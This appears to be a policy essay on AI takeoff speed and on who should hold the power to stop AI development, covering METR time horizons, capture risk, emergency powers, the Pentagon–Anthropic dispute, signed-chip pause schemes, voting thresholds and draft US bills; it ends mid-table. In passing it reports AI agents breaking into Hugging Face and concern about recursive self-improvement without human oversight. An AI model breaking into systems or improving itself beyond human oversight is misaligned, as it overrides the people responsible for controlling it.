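In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI could suddenly become powerful enough to rule the world. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed industry only after factory owners had rebuilt their plants around it, decades after the first power stations opened. A better model reaches the economy through product development, purchasing, staff retraining and regulation, all of which take time. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

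On this view, the best protection is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Banks improve their fraud checks, hospitals keep backups, and many regulators watch the uses of AI in their own fields. This doesn't require a single office that can stop everything, and creating one could make society more fragile. If a government let only a few licensed companies hold powerful AI, everyone would depend on the same suppliers and suffer from the same mistakes.

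The case for dispersing control is strongest when AI progress is slow, because almost none of the delays caused by seeking consent would then do serious harm. Slow progress also makes it harder for one person or group to seize control. A general who wants an army of machines has to order them, get them through trials and wait for factories to build them, which gives legislators time to question the budget.

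This argument is weaker for misuse, because attackers don't have to go through an institution's procurement process. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any institution having to reorganise first. Slow adoption can even give attackers a temporary advantage if they start using a new model immediately while a hospital needs two years to approve it for defence. These points apply less to weapons that require laboratories and materials.

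Kapoor and Narayanan have kept their view through a year of very rapid progress, with one condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They want resilience to become central to managing the risks. Much of their disagreement with people who expect a fast takeoff is therefore about whether self-improvement will happen, and how much it could do before anyone outside the laboratory had to cooperate.

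### How fast AI is improving now

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

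METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can be left alone for 27 hours. Nor does it mean that the agent can do half of a professional's work, because the human testers lack the background knowledge of someone who has worked on a project for years and are closer to new hires or freelancers. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

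The trend has held up better than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 essay, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a large share of their compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

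The trend's implications for ordinary work are more contested. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with OpenAI's data on its internal research work. For 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that the internal figure was growing much more slowly. Critics suggested that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI.

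A fast takeoff would also require judgment about which research to pursue. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures, but those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

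### What pretraining loss adds

Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training.

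Using these results for 13 models, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This could be the start of a takeoff, but there are less dramatic explanations. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. In that case, the faster decline reflects a company catching up, and it should slow.

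Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Tracking loss alone would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress.

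In 2026, loss broke from its trend, but broader capability indices did not. METR's researchers have suggested that this mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Neither measure directly shows how much AI is speeding up AI research, which is what takeoff forecasters most need to know.

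A METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reports. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Competition therefore deprives governments of some of the evidence they would need to judge how urgently to coordinate. This is a drawback of dispersal that a single project would not have in the same form, though it might have other reasons for secrecy.

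### A law that starts in 18 months

One draft bill in Congress would give most of its measures 18 months to take effect. At METR's estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would double five times in that period, making it 32 times as long. A 27-hour horizon would become 864 hours, more than five months of full-time work. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, the horizon would grow 47-fold or 23-fold. If doubling slowed to every seven months, METR's older estimate, it would grow about sixfold.

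All of these figures count from the day the bill passes and assume the trend continues. They also measure the length of tasks, not their danger or difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The gain in ability behind a 32-fold increase therefore depends on the starting length. Even so, a regulator whose tests suit today's models would probably need new ones before it opened.

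Amodei points out that legislation is often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. Much of the 18 months would go on hiring staff, writing rules and letting people object to them, steps that also make an authority competent and hard to abuse. Skipping them would create a central body sooner, but fewer people would have reason to trust it.

In an emergency, then, only those who already have the power to act can use it. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, the executive branch of the US government held that power. A fast takeoff strengthens the case for a central authority, but it also makes that authority more likely to be a president acting under old powers, which is close to what people who fear capture want to avoid. Legislators could reduce the delay by passing a law now that gives an existing agency a narrow power to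 stop models, with an expiry date.

### Choosing a speed

Takeoff speed depends partly on developers, who choose how much compute to give AI research and how much of the work AI may do. The US law that Amodei proposed in November would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such a limit is attractive because it targets the process most likely to turn a manageable takeoff into a fast one. It could leave hospitals and businesses free to use existing models.

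Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leading firm waits for safety knowledge to catch up. The speed of AI development then depends on how fast safety researchers learn, so companies don't have to agree on a delay of a set number of months.

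Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Companies that reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure and which has its own alignment problems. Lorica adds, from Anthropic's post, that they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and would then cross the next limit faster once it opened. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz notes, models that split text differently get different scores.

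Even with a perfect measure, developers would still have to agree to use it. A speed limit is meant to give rivals time to coordinate, but they must coordinate to adopt one. If a limit halved the pace, horizons would double every 7.2 months. Over the same 18 months before a law begins, they would grow about 5.7-fold if the limit started immediately, tenfold if developers took six months to agree on it, and 18-fold if they took a year. Most of the benefit therefore depends on agreeing quickly, even if the limit is rough.

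Companies also have more reason to break a limit when the danger it guards against is greater. A company that would gain only a few weeks from self-improvement has little reason to cheat, but if it believes that the first company to break the limit will dominate all the others, it has a very strong one, and so does any rival that suspects it. Companies can therefore agree on a limit much more easily while progress is moderate and none of them knows whether it will be the leader.

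A company could adopt Pachocki's limits without negotiating, but it would gain little time by acting alone. A government could also impose them on its own companies, though in September the US government opposed a slowdown.

The table compares takeoffs of three approximate lengths: slow (a decade or more), medium (one to several years), and fast (weeks or months).

| Takeoff | What dispersal gains | What dispersal loses | What a central authority gains | What a central authority loses |
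|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Many overseers find and repair faults, and rivals stay close | Some time spent bargaining | Speed that people seldom need | Variety: everyone suffers from its mistakes |
| Medium | Rivals can still expose and resist a plot | Agreements may come after dangerous models | A halt while governments negotiate a wider deal | Time to test its safeguards before it needs its powers |
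| Fast | Protection until one developer pulls away | Nearly all chance of a negotiated halt | Perhaps the only halt that comes in time, if the authority already exists | Any chance for outsiders to correct it, if its leaders abuse their power |

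## Whether a central body could be trusted with the power to stop AI

Anyone who can order AI developers to stop can also choose which developers to leave alone. A central authority might stop developers to prevent a catastrophe, or to rid a favoured company of its competitors. It could help someone take power without building any AI itself.

### How a power to stop could lead to capture

An authority could enforce its rules against some developers and ignore the same faults in others. Suppose that five developers are equally capable, and that ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for time horizons. If the authority halts four of them for six months, the fifth becomes 3.2 times as capable as each of the others. If the halt lasts a year, it becomes ten times as capable. Each halt might look reasonable by itself, because testers can find something wrong with any current model. People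 would notice the abuse only if they could compare the four halted developers with the fifth, which the authority never investigated.

The authority could also exempt its own side. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and many governments would want a similar exemption from a pause. Such an exemption normally helps an army keep up with foreign armies, but during a pause it would leave the army with the only AI in the country that was still improving.

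Emergency powers can outlast the emergency, too. The law behind US export controls expired in August 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force until 2018 by declaring an emergency and renewing it every year. This happened because Congress took 17 years to pass a replacement, not because anyone was trying to seize power. Officials also used export controls when they wanted Anthropic's newest models withdrawn in June 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. A government could easily prolong an AI pause, since nobody can show that a model that was never trained would have been safe.

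A body that can only stop AI has no drones or hacking agents of its own. Its leaders could use AI to rule a country only if they left an ally's systems running, and that ally might prefer to rule alone. If they stopped every developer, the country could lose years of medical and economic progress, but people could still vote, strike and sue. A body that also builds and uses AI doesn't need an ally. It can halt its competitors, keep improving its own models, and then use them against people who no longer have anything comparable.

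It may be hard to limit a central body to stopping AI development. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting", which means halting further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe. Inspectors can enforce a halt if they know who has the chips and whether anyone is training on them. To approve a new model, they must understand how it works, and Carlsmith thinks an international body would struggle to do that unless its members shared their algorithms and other secrets. Officials who could study every developer's methods would have much of the knowledge needed to build the best model themselves.

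Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, still favours restraint. Safety research may at some stage need more time than competing developers would allow. He argues that someone who accepts that this shortage of time could kill everyone, but rules out slowing down, is effectively planning to die in that case. He wants societies to start "building the brakes" so that they can stop if the evidence gets worse.

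Carlsmith also expects restraint to have serious downsides. It would delay the benefits of safe AI, and it could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage. A badly run pause might turn the public against safety measures. Progress could also build up during a pause and then arrive all at once, before society had adapted. He is fairly pessimistic about both national and international rules, but more hopeful about national ones.

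### What leaders have done with emergency powers

About nine in ten national constitutions include emergency provisions, so there is some evidence about how governments use them. In *Emergencies* (2021), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt asked whether stronger emergency powers save lives after natural disasters. Leaders who want extra powers can invent a conspiracy to justify them, so the economists chose events that leaders can't cause, such as earthquakes.

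They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on six questions. Three measure how easily a leader can declare an emergency: who may declare one, who must consent and which events qualify. The other three measure what the leader gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. The data cover up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, with as many as 1,511 observations, each for one country in one year. In simplified form, they estimated

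ln(people killed) = *α* + *β* ln(people affected) + *γ*(emergency powers) + controls,

where the controls include income, population and type of government. If emergency powers work as intended, *γ* should be negative, meaning fewer deaths in disasters of similar size.

More people died in natural disasters in countries whose constitutions gave the leader more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of this pattern. How easily a leader could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall. In severe disasters, governments with more emergency powers also violated rights such as freedom from torture more. *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports the same link between powers and deaths.

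They suspect that some leaders use disasters as a pretext. One of their examples is Rafael Trujillo, who declared martial law and imposed "emergency taxes" after a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in the early 1930s. His dictatorship lasted until 1961.

If leaders caused deaths by abusing emergency powers, the effect should be strongest in years when they declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no significant difference between those years and others, though they warn that these estimates are imprecise. It may also be that governments that already handle disasters badly tend to have sweeping powers on paper, and the statistical controls may not fully account for this.

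Floods also require a different response from AI incidents. After a flood, thousands of local people have to rescue their neighbours, and censorship or martial law can get in their way. One company may be able to switch off a closed model in an hour. The study is therefore better evidence against giving a leader broad powers during an AI emergency than against a narrow power to order a shutdown.

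Leaders also declare emergencies that their constitutions forbid. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13%, as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and in autocracies than in democracies. Among emergencies with domestic causes, unlawful declarations were also more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

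An AI emergency would probably resemble political turmoil more than an earthquake. Experts would disagree about whether the danger was real, as they did over Fable 5 in June, and the government might already dislike the developer that had to stop.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the bans.

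Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Supporters of dispersal rely on companies to refuse in cases like this, so what happened next tests whether a company can withstand the consequences of refusing.

Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each declaration in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided one case in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington decided the other, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

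| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes, and unlawful | No |
| Was the security concern reasonable? | No | Yes |

Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials had also retreated from their main claim, that Anthropic kept a back door into the Pentagon's systems. The company had no such access and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and its two restrictions were only terms in a contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with the company the government called a threat, and officials were still discussing work with Anthropic's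 Mythos model in sensitive areas.

The appeals court's majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. At the hearing in May, one of those judges said that the model would be unpredictable even without a kill switch, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026) defends the government on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He thinks that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic's lawyer argued that a dissatisfied government can simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

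The majority's reasoning would also apply to a central authority, although neither court was considering an order to shut a model down and Anthropic's other customers could keep using Claude. A government that uses AI in war has reason to treat anyone else's power to stop that AI as a security threat, so it would probably demand an exemption for its own models. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon may only have needed time to replace Claude, though that is hard to reconcile with calling Claude a danger.

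The case also suggests that courts might leave an emergency order in force while they review it. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It was reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during an active conflict, and it described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances. The designation therefore stayed in force for more than six months before the court ruled on it.

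The courts may still restrain the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

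When the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 in June, the two sides had already been in court for three months. That made it easy to suspect the government of singling the company out. AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that the order provoked a wave of criticism within two days. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, which is some evidence against a vendetta, although that was a request, not an order.

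Outsiders can't settle the question because the government had published no standard they could check both decisions against. In September an ethics watchdog sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Secrecy can also weaken the response to real emergencies. A company that expects officials to use an incident against it has a reason to report less, and in July both OpenAI and Anthropic had to find out for themselves what their models had done.

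### Companies as the authority

AI companies understand their own models best and can stop them fastest. When one company halts its own model, it gains no power over anyone else, so the danger of capture is small. The danger grows when leading companies set a pace that their competitors must follow.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that each part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If the AI industry funded salaries high enough to attract equally skilled people, the evaluators would depend on the companies they judge. If it didn't, they would eventually apply for jobs at those companies. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

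Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that many people distrust the evaluators as well as the companies. Some safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic or accept free use of their models, and sceptics object to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic. METR was independent enough to disclose Anthropic's redactions in October, but it couldn't make the company release the evidence.

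The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a pause protects dominant firms. Olson reports a similar objection from White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley, who say that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

Whether this would happen depends on the kind of pause. If every developer has to stop where it is, the leader stays in front and newcomers can't challenge it. If the rule forbids only models above a certain level of ability, the followers can catch up to that level, which would take Moonshot about three months by Raschka's measure, and the leaders would lose most of their advantage. The leaders might still benefit if they helped write safety tests that smaller companies couldn't afford to pass.

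### A national government

A national government can enforce its orders, and in a democracy voters can remove it. Critics can point to the dispute with Anthropic, in which the executive decided what counted as a threat, punished the company at once and defended itself in court later. A government that buys AI for its own army and police is also less impartial than it looks.

These objections are strongest against a president or minister who acts alone. One practitioner quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* would give formal authority to a public body with technical staff, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Another warns that a shutdown power is open to abuse if too few people hold it and useless in an emergency if too many do. Even a trustworthy national body would have no power over foreign developers.

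### A single state-run project

A government could also take over frontier AI development. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks what would make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether the United States should pursue one. For people worried about accidents, the main attraction is that one organisation could halt all frontier work in the country without negotiating. A state might also protect model weights from foreign spies better than a private company could.

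Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could stop the project from training a new model. Both junior technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff would also have protected ways to dissent and a channel for urgent warnings, modelled on a US intelligence system called CRITIC. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

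Faster warnings would help with accidents but much less with capture. In this design, reports of danger go to the board, to internal monitoring teams and to officials chosen from the executive branch. If those officials were planning to seize power, they would receive the whistleblower's warning. The project would have a plan for "internal power grabs", but insiders would have to carry it out against their own leaders.

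The government might not need to nationalise the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, could let a president direct so much compute to the state's project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the same law. If a president combined such a project with the power to stop everyone else, the country would lose nearly all the protection that rival developers provide.

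### An international project

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that democracies share control. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project, and other countries could join. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI so that it can pause for a few months at a time without losing to a competitor.

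He argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators and each member would demand safeguards against the others. If each of the nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to rule by force, the chance that at least five did would be 0.09%.

But one of the nine founders, the United States, would hold 52% of the vote, because MacAskill doubts that it would accept less. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the US leader could make them alone, and the chance that this leader is an aspiring dictator would still be 10%.

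Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or how to enforce the agreement, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so the United States couldn't make them alone. But the draft treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include approving members' training runs. Unless that were added, the United States could approve an American company's run and refuse a German one on its own, though enforcing the refusal would take a wider vote.

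The voting rules have another weakness. Companies could buy some of the remaining 23% of the shares, but they would get no votes. If companies bought all of those shares and the project counted only voting shares, the American share of the vote would rise to 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The only remaining limit on the United States in major decisions would be that it needed five other founders to consent.

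MacAskill calls the proposal tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong. He worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions, and thinks the project might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. China could join as an ordinary member, but it would have little reason to hand over its best AI research if it expected to be outvoted.

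### A break-even condition

A central authority is worth having if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected harm it adds. Let Δ*C* be the amount by which it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and *L*<sub>C</sub> the loss if one happens. Let Δ*K* be the amount by which it raises the chance of capture, and *L*<sub>K</sub> the loss from that. The authority is better than dispersed control when

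Δ*C* × *L*<sub>C</sub> > Δ*K* × *L*<sub>K</sub>.

The next two examples use invented numbers. Both set the loss from a catastrophe at 100 and the loss from capture at only 60, because people might one day overthrow a dictatorship.

| | High risk, authority can only stop AI | Lower risk, authority also builds AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without it → with it | 10% → 6% | 3% → 2% |
| Chance of capture without it → with it | 3% → 5% | 3% → 6% |
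| Expected loss prevented | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected loss added | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Better arrangement | Central authority | Dispersed control |

Two people could reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about either how likely each outcome is or how bad it would be, or because they have different authorities in mind. In the second example, the answer changes if the loss from capture is 30 instead of 60, because the authority then adds an expected loss of only 0.9. Someone who expects AI to make a dictatorship permanent would put the loss from capture much closer to 100.

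The authority's reach matters as much as its honesty. Suppose that, in the first example, it can give orders to developers who account for 60% of the danger, and prevents two-thirds of the catastrophes they would cause. This lowers the original 10% risk by four percentage points. If most of the danger came from foreign developers and open-weight models, and the authority's orders covered only 15% of the danger, the same success rate would lower the risk by one point. The authority would then prevent an expected loss of 1.0 but add 1.2, so dispersed control would be better.

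The change in capture risk is a net figure, since an authority can also stop a private developer that is preparing to seize power. The authority might lower the risk of a private takeover by two points but add four points of its own. If it prevented more attempts to seize power than it enabled, the two aims would not conflict. A fuller calculation would also count the harm from mistaken stops. In the first example, that harm would have to exceed 2.8 on the same scale to change the answer.

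Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and Δ*K* may be the hardest to measure. The 13% of emergency declarations that were unlawful does not equal the chance of capture, because many unlawful emergencies end without a dictatorship, and a lawful one can lead to dictatorship. But the condition shows why a person might accept one central authority and reject another. A body that can only stop AI might prevent nearly as many catastrophes as one that also builds it, while adding much less risk of capture.

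## Arrangements that unify the power to stop and divide the power to use

Even for a body that can only stop AI, someone has to decide who belongs to it, how many members must agree to a stop, and when the stop ends. Several proposals try to answer these questions while leaving many companies free to develop or sell AI, so that a would-be ruler still faces rivals.

### Chips that need permission to run

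In *d/acc*, an essay on building defensive technology without giving more power to central authorities, Buterin (2025) describes a way to slow AI down everywhere at once. Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let the chip run only if it received three digital signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. At least one of the three bodies would have no military ties.

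The same signatures would work on every chip, so the bodies would have to authorise all of them or none. Buterin wants this because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them. Every company and army would keep its own chips and use them as it liked until the bodies withheld a signature.

All-or-nothing control works only if everyone can see the signatures. If the three bodies could send them privately to one government, its chips would keep running while everyone else's stopped, and that government would have a monopoly. Buterin mentions that chips could also require proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. He treats this as optional, but a scheme meant to prevent capture would probably need it.

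The bodies would withhold their signatures if they saw signs that near-superintelligent AI was starting to risk catastrophic damage. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years without affecting consumer devices. The chips would restart only once all three bodies signed, so any one of them could prolong the stop.

Weekly signatures are too slow for incident response. A chip that received its signatures on Monday would run until the following Monday, so a decision to stop it would take three and a half days on average to have any effect. The attack on Hugging Face was over in 46 hours. Withholding signatures would also shut down a model that a hospital is using along with a training run, because both run on the same kinds of chips. Officials who knew this might hesitate until it was too late.

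The scheme would also need years of preparation, because chips already in use don't have the component. If the world's AI compute doubled every year, every new industrial chip had the component and the old chips stayed in service, chips with the component would provide 90% of the compute after about 3.3 years and 99% after about 6.6.

Buterin would rather start with legal liability for people who use, sell or develop AI, and would turn to controls on the chips only if convinced that liability was too weak. He calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

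### How many votes a stop should need

The chips Buterin proposes need signatures from all three bodies to run, so any one body can stop them. Other rules could require two bodies, a majority, or all of them to agree to a stop.

Suppose that five bodies share the power to stop AI. Each recognises a real emergency with probability 90% and raises a false alarm with probability 10%, and they judge independently. If a stop needs *k* votes, its chance is

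P(stop) = the sum, from *j* = *k* to 5, of C(5, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *j*),

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* bodies out of five. In a real emergency *p* is 0.9, and otherwise it is 0.1.

| Votes needed out of five | Real emergencies that lead to a stop | False stops when there is no emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
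| 4 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

A majority rule does well at both catching real emergencies and avoiding false stops. Whether to lower the threshold to two votes depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The change would raise the share of real emergencies caught by 0.8 percentage points, but it would also raise the rate of false stops by about 7.3 points. If only one proposed stop in a hundred concerns a real emergency, the lower threshold is worthwhile when missing an emergency does at least 890 times as much harm as stopping by mistake. That could easily be true if the stop lasts two days and the emergency might become a pandemic. It is much less likely to be true if the stop takes away most of the world's compute for two years. A short stop should therefore need fewer votes than a long one, and extending a stop should need more votes than starting it.

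These results depend heavily on the bodies being independent and honest. The next table gives the share of emergencies caught, followed by the share of false stops, when one of those assumptions fails. In the row for shared mistakes, the same misleading evidence causes all five bodies to err together 5% of the time, though each is still wrong 10% of the time overall.

| | One vote needed | Three votes needed | Five votes needed |
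|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and honest | 99.999% / 41% | 99.1% / 0.9% | 59% / 0.001% |
| Shared mistakes | 95% / 28% | 94.9% / 5.1% | 72% / 5% |
| One body takes a bribe to oppose every stop | 99.99% / 34% | 94.8% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| One body takes a bribe to support every stop | 100% / 100% | 99.6% / 5.2% | 66% / 0.01% |

When bodies share mistakes, their majority is about six times as likely to be wrong, and adding more bodies that rely on the same evidence could never bring its error rate below 5%. Five regulators who all rely on one company's test results would have this problem. Giving three of them their own testers would help more than adding a sixth regulator, because the two who still shared evidence could not form a majority alone.

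Bribery does the most damage when a decision to stop AI requires either a unanimous vote or only one vote. If the vote must be unanimous, bribing one body prevents every stop, just as bribing one deputy could block legislation in the Polish Sejm. If one vote is enough, bribing one body lets the briber stop AI at any time. Under majority rule, the briber must bribe three bodies to gain full control, although bribing one still makes mistakes more common.

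Even under a good rule, repeated votes make a false stop more likely. If the five bodies vote every week and make new, independent mistakes each time, a majority rule has a 36% chance of at least one false stop in a year. If a single vote is enough to force a stop, the chance reaches 93% after only five weeks. In Buterin's scheme, even if each of the three bodies mistakenly withheld its signature only once in a thousand weeks, there would be a 14% chance of a false stop each year. Real officials would probably make fewer new mistakes than this, because someone who was sensibly unworried last week is likely to be unworried this week too.

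Voting again can also correct a missed emergency. The chance that all five bodies agree rises from 59% in the first week to 83% by the second, again if their mistakes are independent, though the danger continues in the meantime. But someone who wants a stop for bad reasons could keep calling votes until one passed. Requiring new evidence before a second vote could prevent this.

### Three bills in Congress

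Members of the US Congress have proposed a simpler division, in which many companies develop AI and one national regulator can block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, compares three such proposals. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, is still a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service).

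| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
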